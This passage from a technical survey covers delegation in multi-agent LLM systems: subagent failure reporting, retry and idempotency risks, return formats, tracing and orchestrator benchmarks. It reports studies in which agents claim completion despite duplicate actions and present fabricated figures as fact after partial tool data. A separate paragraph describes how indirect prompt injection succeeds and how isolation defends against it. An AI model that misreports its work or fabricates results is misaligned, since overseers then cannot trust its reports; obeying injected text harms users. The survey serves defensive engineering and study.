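| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
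| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

With the reports, GPT-5 closed about a sixth of its gap to the single agent, while GPT-OSS scored lower. Each change is roughly 10 of 120 answers. The original scores have confidence intervals of about ±8 to 10 points, so it is uncertain whether the reports helped or hurt either model.

A failure report may have given the orchestrator too little to work with. Without web access, it couldn't open another page and could only call a new subagent with the same small budget. To benefit from the report, it would have had to name the blocked site in the next brief or suggest a different source. As in the bridge example, admitting a failure improves the final answer only if the orchestrator responds well. GPT-OSS's orchestrators may have given up on usable answers because reports of blocked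 pages made those answers look doubtful, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Other researchers have built failure reporting into the system, so that it depends less on what a subagent includes in its final message. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) keeps a shared "Failure Memory" that both the agents and the surrounding software add to. It records failures such as inaccessible sources, repeated queries and rejected claims, counts how often each one recurs, and strengthens the warning against trying it again. Each agent sees only the records relevant to its role. The memory would let a second subagent see which pages had blocked the first without adding the first one's whole trajectory to any other agent's context.

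*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets a subagent pause and tell the orchestrator about its progress, its uncertainty and any obstacles. The orchestrator can then revise the subagent's setup or stop it. In the *The Calamity Club* case, the subagent could have asked whether a novel would do. But a subagent has to recognise that something is wrong before it can ask, and the one that guessed 1913 may not have.

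### Causes the experiment does not separate

Besides what the final model could see, the single agent and the delegated systems differed in their search limits and instructions. The single agent's prompt told it to search if it didn't know an answer. The subagent's prompt told it to use its tools "judiciously" and not to use them if it knew the answer and expected to find nothing new. The orchestrator's instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions but did not mention that it could search the web. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy.

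Running the same subagents, prompts and limits with an orchestrator that read the full trajectories would have helped to separate the possible causes of the lower accuracy. If accuracy had then risen to the single agent's level, hiding the steps would have been the likely cause. Stojanovska and colleagues point out that passing on complete trajectories would undo the saving in context. That matters in a real product, but each subagent here made at most two searches and three page visits, so the test would have been feasible.

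The tasks were also too short for isolation to help much. About 60% of the search trajectories for an item contained only one search. The single agent's context probably seldom grew long enough for serious context rot, so delegation had its drawbacks without its main benefit. The researchers chose independent facts to avoid the added difficulty of subtasks that depend on one another, and they see failures on such simple tasks as a reason to worry about complex ones. That worry is reasonable for distorted briefs, but delegation could still have a better balance of benefits and drawbacks on a task too large for one context.

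### Studies in which delegation helped

*Lost in Delegation* appeared in November 2026, and none of the studies discussed here repeats its design. The clearest conflicting result comes from *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar kind of task on a much larger scale. Its agents had to fill in tables of facts from the web, such as the date, city and venue of every concert Taylor Swift gave over 15 years. A complete table contained about 2,000 facts on average in the Chinese questions and 940 in the English ones. With subagents, all seven models filled in more cells correctly, and their F1 scores for individual cells rose by 3.0 to 6.8 points.

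With subagents, the models also made roughly 2 to 4 times as many searches and 3 to 6 times as many page visits. A single Claude Sonnet 4 agent averaged only 8 searches for a whole table, so it may simply have stopped too early. *Lost in Delegation* also allowed more searches with delegation, but a single agent could usually find five facts well within its limits.

*SwarmBench* includes a task based on WideSearch and likewise bars the orchestrator from using tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.01 on it alone and 19.05 as an orchestrator, though as an orchestrator it could choose other models as subagents. Orchestrators were generally worse at combining the subagents' results than at dividing the task or writing the assignments. A large search can therefore benefit from subagents even when the orchestrator combines their results poorly.

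In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general rule based on how the steps of a trajectory depend on one another. They link two steps if removing the earlier one from the history would make the later one clearly worse. If a link is the only connection between two parts of the trajectory (a "bridge edge"), a subagent can take over there with little information from the other part.

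Their results with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly fit the rule. On Deep Research Bench II, which scores research reports, three of the four delegation methods beat the single agent with both models. Yuan and colleagues' own method did best, raising DeepSeek's score from 51.5 to 55.2 and Luna's from 52.8 to 55.7. On command-line tasks, where steps depend closely on earlier ones, all four methods did worse than the single agent.

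Delegation often lowered accuracy on five unrelated books, even though by this rule they should be ideal for subagents. A task with independent parts can be divided, but it also has to be large enough for dividing it to help, and the brief has to preserve the question. The amount of computation matters too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents usually matched or beat groups when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

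*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much delegation instructions can matter. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents and 50.0 with a delegation tool whose only guidance was a description of its inputs. It scored 57.7 when instructions encouraged delegation, required full briefs and made subagents cite their sources. Each brief had to explain why the subtask mattered, what the orchestrator already knew, what was still uncertain and which approaches had failed. DeepSeek also delegated more often under these instructions, so better briefs may not account for the whole gain.

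The orchestrator in SearchSwarm keeps its own web tools. After training, Lan and colleagues' model often used them to open the pages its subagents had cited, which the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* could not do. Lan and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model that Stojanovska and colleagues tested, and it scored 66.5 on the 200 questions. They give no score for it before training, and their training examples taught it to search as well as to delegate, so the result doesn't show how much it gained from delegation.

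Sharing information between agents can also help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that agents working independently did 35% worse than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus, while more structured coordination brought modest gains. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents that shared their findings through a common hub scored 71.2 on BrowseComp, compared with 56.2 for a more conventional group on the same model.

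Newer models still differ as orchestrators. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents were given an engineering task in which they set up a language model on a server and earned simulated income based on its speed. When subagents were optional, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used any. When the task required at least five, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per hour of processor time, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol did all the work on the graphics processors itself, so every experiment had to wait for it. It used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone.

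## Retries and failed tool calls

When a web search hits a blocked page, the worst outcome is a missing answer. But subagents can also send emails, charge cards and start deployments, and an unreported retry may repeat one of those actions. The number of retries is also useful for judging an answer, since one that took three attempts is often less reliable than one that came on the first.

### Where a retry can happen

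A retry can start at any level of a delegated system. Often ordinary software makes the decision, not a model.

| Repeated step | What decides | What the level above learns |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model's provider | Client library or harness | Nothing. The model reads the same text again |
| Network request inside a tool | Client library | The subagent sees one call and one result |
| Tool call | Subagent | The subagent has the error in its context, but the orchestrator learns of it only from the return |
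| Whole subagent run | Harness | The orchestrator sees one call that took longer |
| Delegation | Orchestrator | The orchestrator has both returns, and the user sees the final answer |

The lower levels often retry by default. *Retries*, a documentation page for one of AWS's SDKs, gives a standard limit of three attempts for calls that fail with a timeout or similar error.

Retries at several levels multiply. Suppose the town archive in the bridge example is down. The client library requests the page three times per tool call, each subagent makes the call three times, and the orchestrator sends the brief to two subagents in turn. The archive then receives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. The orchestrator's context contains two calls, each subagent's contains three, and none shows the total. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers that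 each try three times, which can send a struggling database 3⁵ = 243 times its usual load and keep it from recovering. For operations that use few resources, it generally recommends retrying at only one point.

The full product arises only when a failure lasts. If each request fails independently one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand, so the levels above rarely need to retry. This is a reason to retry short network faults at the lowest level. Retrying there also uses fewer tokens, since restarting a subagent over one failed page can mean repeating all its rounds, which came to 126,000 tokens of reading in the earlier calculation.

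### Repeating an action that may have succeeded

Unlike a search, a payment isn't safe to repeat after a timeout, because the caller can't tell whether the first one went through. The request may have been lost on the way, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or the service may still be processing it.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated billing, email, ticket and deployment services, with instructions to do everything exactly once. The software behind the services kept a record of every action that took effect. The six strongest models usually checked before they tried again, which worked only when there was something to see:

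| What happened to the request | What an immediate check finds | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | The completed action | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | The agent has no reason to check | 74% |

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the second case. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time *T* when the first request has died, which requires sending the request again. If the first request is instead still on its way, and takes longer than *T* plus the delay before new records become visible, the agent sees the same things as if it had died, so it sends the request again and causes a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

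In a test with four of the models, Li added a client library that retried requests up to three times after timeouts and server errors, without telling the model. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The library resent requests before the model had a chance to check whether the first attempt had worked.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without repeating the action. When Li let every action accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, and in two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry.

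In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) turn this into a rule. A retry is justified if it reuses a key that the service still honours for the same operation, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended, left no effect and can't take effect later. A retry that meets neither condition may still turn out well if the first attempt happened to fail, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the retry was safe.

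Context isolation makes both conditions harder to meet. If a subagent's payment times out and the orchestrator sends the same brief to a new subagent, the new one doesn't have the old key or know about the first attempt. It will probably create a new key, so the service will treat the retry as a new payment. Neither Li nor Liu and colleagues tested delegated retries, but the risk follows from how the keys work. The harness could avoid it by fixing one key per intended action. The subagent could also return the key to the orchestrator, but the brief that passes it on must clearly explain what the key is for. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid key labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always used the right key.

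A harness can also check whether a failed call took effect before retrying it, without involving the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper that does this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. On a simulated task that required sending a customer exactly one welcome message, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% at the highest fault rate. They used one small model and 25 runs per setting. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, so the benefit apparently came from checking. Such a wrapper can't detect requests still in progress, and it may make the model less careful. When Li's harness told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify before any identical retry, the model asked a human for help less often after late requests, and duplicates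 in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

An orchestrator would probably not learn any of this from what the subagent returns. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Agents under injected faults

Where the decision to retry belongs to the model, its behaviour after an error matters a great deal. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between agents and their tools that could pass results through unchanged or cause faults on purpose. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) It produced six kinds of fault:

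- **Minor mistake:** a few words in the result have a wrong character.
- **Incorrect output:** random values replace about a third of the words.
- **Invalid output:** the result has the wrong data type.
- **Explicit error:** the agent gets an error message in place of a result.
- **Delayed response:** the result arrives 30 seconds late.
- **Silent drop:** no result ever arrives.

A fault could be permanent, occur once, or come and go. The researchers took the mix of faults from 57,240 discussion threads in the public repositories of 1,774 MCP tool servers. Permanent faults made up 91% of the mix, and permanent explicit errors alone made up 66%. People rarely report a problem that disappears by itself, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often tools fail.

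They ran 25 tasks three times each with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent stacks: OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain, and the planning loop from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the method for generating tasks. They ran every combination without the fault program, with it switched to pass-through, and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs counted as 0.

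With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the stack and model, so most of the drop came from answers that looked complete. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

None of the three stacks repeats a failed tool call by itself. The model sees the error and decides what to do next, and its choices differed by stack:

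| Stack | Called the same tool again | Called another tool | Stopped calling tools and answered | Runs with a retry loop, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 21% | 68% | 11% | 25 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% | 6 |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% | 7 |

A retry loop here means at least three consecutive calls to the same failing tool. The longest had 12 consecutive retries, in a run that used 22 tool calls and about 48,000 tokens. Another run with a retry loop, on the same scientific computing task, used 52 calls and 108,000 tokens. The MCP-Bench agent loop makes several times as many tool calls as the others, which gives it more chances to get stuck. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the models typically guessed that they had formatted the call wrongly and tried a variation. None worked out that the fault was permanent. Nearly all the faults were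 permanent, so repeating the call was almost always useless, and the experiment can't show how well these agents handle short outages.

This experiment had no subagents, so it tests where agents decide to retry and how well they do it, not what happens when an orchestrator can't see the retries. Scores fell by 60% even though the model that wrote the answer also received the error messages, so showing an orchestrator every error would not be enough to make it recover well. Hiding errors could still cause a problem if a subagent answers from memory after a tool fails, as one agent in the experiment did when it could not reach a conference database. That answer scored 9.4, but the next one might be out of date, so the orchestrator would need to know that it came from memory.

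### Retry limits by type of action

Sinha (2026), in *AnovaX*, describes a small voice assistant for desktop computers that takes the decision away from the model. A language model writes a plan, and a Python program acts as the orchestrator and starts a subagent for each step. Most of these subagents are short pieces of ordinary code. Each type has its own retry limit:

| Action | Retries after a failure |
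|---|---|
| Opening a web page | 2 |
| Opening an application | 1 |
| Typing or pressing keys | 0 |
| Taking a screenshot, reading the clock, speaking | 0 |

If a web page fails to load, the program retries up to two times because short network problems are common. It doesn't retry typing, because part of the text may already be on the screen and a second attempt would add to it. The program waits half a second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time.

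When a plan ends, the orchestrator receives a record of which steps were completed, which step failed and with what error, and which steps were never attempted. Suppose the user wants to open a text editor, write a note and press Enter, and the typing fails. The record shows that the editor is open, the typing failed and Enter has not been pressed. The model then generates new steps from a second prompt, for up to six rounds. With this record, it can continue from the open editor. If it received only a report that the task had failed, it might open the editor again.

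The record marks a step as "failed" whether it had no effect, a partial effect or its full effect, and the difference matters for safety. For example, the program stops any typing that takes longer than 30 seconds, and by then half the note may be in the editor. The record also marks a step as "completed" if its code raised no error, even when the text went into the wrong window, because the subagents never look at the screen. Sinha concedes this and adds that the recovery rounds can keep trying variants of the same bad idea. He tested the assistant by hand, with five tries for each kind of request, so there is no measurement of how much the retry limits or the record help.

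### What the number of attempts reveals

Even when retries are harmless, their number can be evidence about the answer. Suppose half of an orchestrator's subtasks are easy and half are hard, and the orchestrator can't tell which is which. Each attempt by a subagent has one of three outcomes:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer that the subagent accepts | Failure that the subagent notices |
|---|---|---|---|
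| Easy subtask | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Hard subtask | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The subagent repeats the subtask until it notices no failure, then returns its answer. To return an answer from attempt *k*, it must first notice *k* − 1 failures. For an easy subtask, the probability that attempt *k* produces the return is therefore 0.08ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.92, and the probability that it produces a correct one is 0.08ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.90. For a hard subtask, the figures are 0.6ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.40 and 0.6ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.20. Both types are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

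P(correct | attempt *k*) = (0.08ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.90 + 0.6ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.20) / (0.08ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.92 + 0.6ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.40).

An answer returned on the first attempt has a 1.10 / 1.32, or about 83%, chance of being correct. For an answer returned on the third attempt, the chance is 0.0778 / 0.1499, or about 52%. If the orchestrator's context doesn't include the number of attempts, its estimate has to average over all of them. The subagent eventually gets 0.90 / 0.92 = 97.8% of easy subtasks right and 0.20 / 0.40 = 50% of hard ones, which averages about 74%.

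| Attempt that produced the answer | Share of all answers | Chance that the subtask was easy | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | 70% | 83% |
| Second | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| Third | 7% | 4% | 52% |
| Fourth or later | 11% | under 1% | 50% |
| Unknown | 100% | 50% | 74% |

The retry count helps the orchestrator estimate whether a subtask was hard. The retries themselves don't make the answer worse, because a hard subtask has a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer whichever attempt produces it. The 34% of answers that took more than one attempt contain 58% of the wrong ones, so checking only those would find more than half of the errors with about a third of the work of checking every answer.

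The calculation assumes that attempts at a subtask of a given difficulty are independent, but real attempts often aren't. A subagent may learn from an error and do better the second time, or it may run into the same broken tool every time, in which case the fifth failure adds no information beyond the first. Iannillo and colleagues found a similar pattern among completed runs with at least one fault. The number of faults did not predict a lower score, mostly because one permanent fault had usually affected the run from its first tool call.

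The cause of a failure also affects whether it is evidence that a subtask is hard. In the example, each noticed failure multiplies the odds that the subtask is hard rather than easy by 0.60 / 0.08 = 7.5. A server outage that interrupts easy and hard subtasks equally often has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. If the orchestrator received a single count of both kinds of failure, it would distrust good answers because of server problems.

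In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made particular tool calls fail. For faults that a retry could not fix, 45.1% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call ended in a correct answer, compared with 19.0% of runs with two retries and 10.9% with three or more. Most of the decline comes from runs in which the agent admitted failure. Of the runs that did give an answer, about 69%, 62% and 61% were correct. This smaller decline is in the direction the example predicts, but the last two figures are based on 26 and 23 runs.

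Their results also show a weakness in relying on the count. The faults that most often led to invented or wrong answers caused no error. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in a false answer stated as fact. One agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750. No call had failed, so the agent had no reason to retry. In the example, such a return would be among the wrong answers from a first attempt, where the orchestrator's confidence is highest.

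### Which retries can stay hidden

A retry can safely stay out of the orchestrator's context if repeating the step does no harm and the failure doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Retrying a search after a dropped connection meets both conditions if the next attempt succeeds, as does repeating a request to the model's provider. Developers still need these retries in the trace because they cost money and can multiply.

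If an action with lasting effects has no idempotency key and its outcome is unknown, neither the client library nor the subagent should silently repeat it. The subagent should tell the orchestrator what it tried to do and that the action may have succeeded. If the action has a key, retries with that key can stay out of the orchestrator's context once the service has confirmed the result. Until then, the orchestrator also needs the key, so that it can give it to any other subagent it starts.

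The subagent should also report failures that cast doubt on its answer, such as a calculation that did not add up or a test that failed twice before it passed. It should report changes of method too. If a page stayed blocked and the subagent used another source or answered from memory, the orchestrator is relying on different evidence from what it asked for. The cause of a failure is more useful than a count of attempts, because "three attempts" could mean two outages or two wrong answers.

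The harness can supply part of this by attaching a list of failed calls to the subagent's return. It can't list a failure that produced no error, and telling the subagent to be honest doesn't solve that. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall, but did not fall when the tool had returned partial data. If the tool stated how many rows exist as well as how many it returned, the subagent could tell when rows were missing.

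## Deciding what a subagent returns

By default, a subagent usually returns its last message. LangChain warns that subagents often do research through tool calls and then leave the results out of that message. A return such as "I have finished the search" gives the orchestrator nothing to use. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance what a return must contain.

### Last message, selected state or full history

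LangChain suggests two remedies. The developer can tell the subagent what to return and remind it that the orchestrator receives only the final message, or the function that runs the subagent can add to that message before passing it on. Agents in LangChain's framework have a "state", a set of named values that includes the message history and anything else the developer stores there, such as a list of the pages the subagent opened. The function can copy selected values into the orchestrator's state along with the final text. A list compiled by software is complete even if the subagent's message omits a page, but the orchestrating model receives the list only if the developer also puts it into a message.

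The function could also return the subagent's full history. The orchestrator would then have nearly everything it would have had from doing the work itself, and its context would grow almost as fast.

### Forked subagents

How much history goes down to the subagent is a separate setting from how much comes back. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, describe LangChain's "forked" subagents, which change only the first. Suppose an orchestrator has traced an error to a particular function and wants a subagent to fix it:

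1. The orchestrator calls the subagent with a brief such as "Update the retry logic based on the timeout issue we identified".
2. The framework copies the orchestrator's entire state into the subagent, including its instructions, conversation and tool results.
3. It removes the unfinished tool call from the end of the copy and adds the brief as a user message, with a fixed introduction explaining the subagent's role.
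4. The subagent continues from there, editing files and running tests in its own copy of the conversation.
5. The framework gives the orchestrator the subagent's final message as the result of the original call.

An isolated subagent could do little with this brief because it would lack the context to identify the timeout issue. The forked subagent has the whole investigation in its context, but the orchestrator receives no more information about the repair than it would from an isolated subagent.

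Bengre and Curme say forking can be faster and cheaper because the copied history is already in the provider's cache and the subagent needn't read the same files again, but they give no measurements. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, including a 60,000-token history in each of a subagent's nine calls costs as much as 54,000 new tokens. Forking saves money only if it would cost more than that for an isolated subagent to find the same information.

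They recommend forking for work already in progress and for a subagent that saves decisions from the conversation to memory. Researchers working in parallel should start fresh, since each needs only its own question. Reviewers should also start fresh, because the orchestrator's reasoning could bias them, as Cognition found too. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a similar choice for applications built on Claude, where again a fork returns only its final message.

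### One search in three formats

The invented search for the opening year of the Harl Street Bridge shows how many tokens different returns use. Suppose the search results, the page about the wrong bridge, the archive page and the newspaper page take 3,000 tokens each, and the failed page load takes 200. The subagent's steps then total 12,200 tokens.

| Return | Tokens | Contents | What the orchestrator can check |
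|---|---|---|---|
| Last message | 15 | "The bridge opened in 1911 (town archive)." | Whether it received a year and a named source |
| Record with sources | 150 | 1911, with the archive's address and the relevant sentence; 1912, with the newspaper's address; a note that the conflict is unresolved; one failed page load | Whether the reported sources agree and, if it has web access, whether the pages support the two years |
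| Full history | 12,200 | Every search result and page | Whether the archive gives 1911, whether the subagent rejected the right bridge by mistake, and which search results it never opened |

The orchestrator rereads each return on every later call. If it researches five bridges one after another, it reads the first return five times and the last one once, for fifteen readings in all. Across those readings, returning only the last messages adds 225 tokens, returning the records adds 2,250, and returning the full histories adds 183,000.

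For this task, the record seems clearly the best choice, since it shows the disagreement between the sources for 135 extra tokens per bridge. But it works only if the subagent includes the newspaper in it. The full history would always include the newspaper, but the orchestrator would have to notice it among 61,000 tokens on five bridges. Much of that would be dates, the kind of competing text that lowered accuracy in Liu's tests.

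### Fields, sources and unresolved problems

Ordinary software can reject some bad answers if a subagent returns typed fields. When a year must be a whole number, "early twentieth century" fails the check, but a false "1915" passes. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) therefore uses a record with fields for evidence and unresolved items as well as results. The entries point to stored objects that the agents' messages cannot change. An agent that receives the record must open those objects, confirm that they are the right versions and recheck the evidence before relying on it.

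It also helps if a subagent's return separates what software recorded from what the model wrote. *Handoff Debt* (2026), about coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, gives an example of a two-part handoff. The first part lists the changed files, the last test command and its failing result. The second contains the previous agent's notes, including its uncertainty about whether the change preserves existing behaviour. The next agent can treat the failed test as a fact and the notes as an opinion.

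In AOrchestra, Ruan and colleagues have a reviewing model summarise each subagent's trajectory and list what is complete and what remains. The model compares the trajectory with the original task, so it may detect a requirement that the orchestrator left out of the brief, which a reviewer given only the brief could not do.

Short summaries can distort even the items they keep. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests how hand-offs weaken restrictions, including when a summary turns an instruction to stop into a caveat. For example, "do not publish before legal approval" might become "legal approval is still pending". In *Context Cartography*, a mostly theoretical paper, Wu and Gartner (2026) describe a related problem in which one agent's summary omits distinctions that another agent needs. They recommend storing the original before summarising it.

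Restricting returns also has a security benefit. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a single context the agent rereads such text at every later step. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks that began in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those that began in the third. The AgentSys system runs each tool call in a subagent and passes the orchestrator only values that fit a fixed schema. Isolation alone reduced the success rate to 2.19%, and further checks cut it to 0.78% on the AgentDojo benchmark. An ordinary last message gives weaker protection, because a deceived subagent can copy the attacker's words into it. Anthropic's software scans returns for text that imitates system messages and neutralises or flags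 it, but does not delete or reword anything. Even with a schema, a page can supply a false year, and the subagent still reads the attack.

### Stored files and inspection on request

Anthropic recommends files mainly for finished results such as code and reports, but a file can also hold the evidence for a subagent's short return. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in agents' traces, has its subagents return short summaries and write the full evidence for each hypothesis to a file. In the bridge example, the orchestrator could read five 150-token records and then open the stored archive and newspaper pages for the one bridge with conflicting dates. That would add 6,000 tokens to its context, about a tenth of what five full histories would add.

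The orchestrator still has to detect a possible problem before it opens a file. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives part of this decision to a controller, a program that manages what the agent reads. The agent's condensed notes contain links to archived evidence. If a recognised failure occurs while the notes contain conclusions that could be revised, the controller can restore the evidence behind work the agent had treated as finished. For example, if an agent found at step 6 that a configuration could cause a particular failure, and that failure appears much later, the controller can restore the observation even though the current notes no longer mention it. Some evidence was never linked to a conclusion, so the controller also searches the archive for records whose file paths or terms match the current work.

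*Harness as a Language* (2026) lets the orchestrator ask for more detail in advance. Its instructions for improving other agents tell the orchestrator to have subagents return their session histories along with their results, and to read the histories of failed tasks in particular. In one design for agents that prove software correct, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the orchestrator the subagent's full transcript, including tool calls. The orchestrator can then either start a new subagent with fresh advice or resume the old one where it stopped. Resuming needs no summary, since the subagent still has every failed proof attempt in its context.

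### How well models manage subagents

Access to this material is useful only if orchestrators use it well. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026) tested twelve models as orchestrators on 41 synthetic scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The scenarios contain 258 rounds, each with a task that a program checks. The orchestrator can read only text and cannot open some folders, so it has to delegate work on images, recordings and the files in those folders. All orchestrators use the same subagents, which run on two Gemma models.

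The overall score is the share of rounds passed multiplied by the average of four management measures. Two of these measure how many of its permitted tools and files a subagent actually used. The other two measure whether read-only subagents had no tools for changing files and whether image and audio specialists worked on images and audio. The table shows seven of the twelve models. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the orchestrator reused a subagent.

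| Orchestrator | Rounds passed | Permitted files that subagents opened | Overall score | Subagent calls that continued an earlier session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 60.0 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 51.0 | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 44.4% | 50.4 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 43.2% | 48.5 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 46.3% | 46.4 | 2% |
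| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 11.7% | 15.3 | 0% |

Even the best orchestrator failed a quarter of the rounds, and almost no model got every round of any scenario right. Every model gave its subagents access to at least twice as many files as the subagents opened. The extra access increases the damage a misbehaving subagent could do, and Xiong and colleagues found no sign that it improved the answers. Each model ran the benchmark once, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

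Some failures occurred after the orchestrator had the information it needed. In one scenario, it acknowledged in the conversation that a correction was pending but never made the correction in the document it had to deliver. In another, it took a humidity reading from a written transcript that had been flagged as unreliable, when it should have sent the original material to a specialist. Correct returns from subagents don't guarantee a pass, because only the orchestrator's combined answer counts.

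The orchestrators also have a tool called `InspectSubagent`. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the models used it and did not run the benchmark without it, so its effect is unknown. None of the four management measures rewards checking a subagent's work. The closest evidence is how often orchestrators continued an earlier session, which would let them ask a subagent how it reached its answer. Most rarely did this, and those that did may have been assigning more work. A fair test of inspection would give the same orchestrators the same returns with and without the tool, and count how many false returns they caught.

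### Linked records

People who want to inspect a subagent's work need a trace that connects it to the orchestrator's work. In distributed tracing, all records of one task share a trace identifier, and each operation (a "span") also stores the identifier of the operation that started it. Software can use these links to draw the task as a tree. Sentry's *When agents orchestrate agents, who's watching?* applies this method to agents, nesting each subagent's model and tool calls under the call that started the subagent.

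Claude Code keeps similar records in separate files. Pearce shows in *Inside the subagent trace file* that the orchestrator's record of a delegation contains the duration, token total, number of calls to each tool and final summary, while the subagent's steps are in another file. To find the newspaper in the bridge example, a developer would start from the sentence in the final report, find the delegation that returned it, follow the link to the subagent's file and read the pages the subagent had opened.

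*Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* examined transcripts from three sessions on one computer. All 70 subagents had a small extra file naming the tool call that had started them. Of the 32 links checked for a matching call and result, 30 had both, and the other two belonged to subagents started by other subagents. In one session, the orchestrator started three subagents, which started seven more, so anyone who read only the orchestrator's transcript would have missed most of them. In another, the subagents' transcripts took up 200 MB and the orchestrator's took up 101 MB.

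A complete trace doesn't correct anything by itself. The 70 subagents left 8,827 records, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 25 hours. OpenClaw, an agent program, makes spot checks easier by letting users open a subagent's transcript beside the orchestrator's conversation, but they still have to know which subagent to look at. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, notes that judging whether an output is correct requires checks beyond the trace.

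Software can read more traces than people can. Insights Generator searches them for wrong actions, silent errors and steps an agent should have taken but didn't. Its orchestrator isn't allowed to generalise from one subagent's sample, and a second kind of subagent must confirm each finding with statistical evidence. But the orchestrator works mainly from compact summaries, so it could miss a problem that its subagents left out. A review after the system has delivered its answer can improve the next run, though it comes too late for a user who has already relied on that answer. These reviews are also possible only if the provider lets the developer read the records.

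### Checking an answer and checking how it was reached

Many systems already include a verification step, but a poor check can give false confidence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its taxonomy, MAST, attributes 23.5% of failures to verification: the system stopped too early in 6.2%, checked incompletely or not at all in 8.2%, and checked incorrectly in 9.1%. Some checks were so superficial that a chess program could pass because its code compiled, without being tested against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised one system's success by 15.6%.

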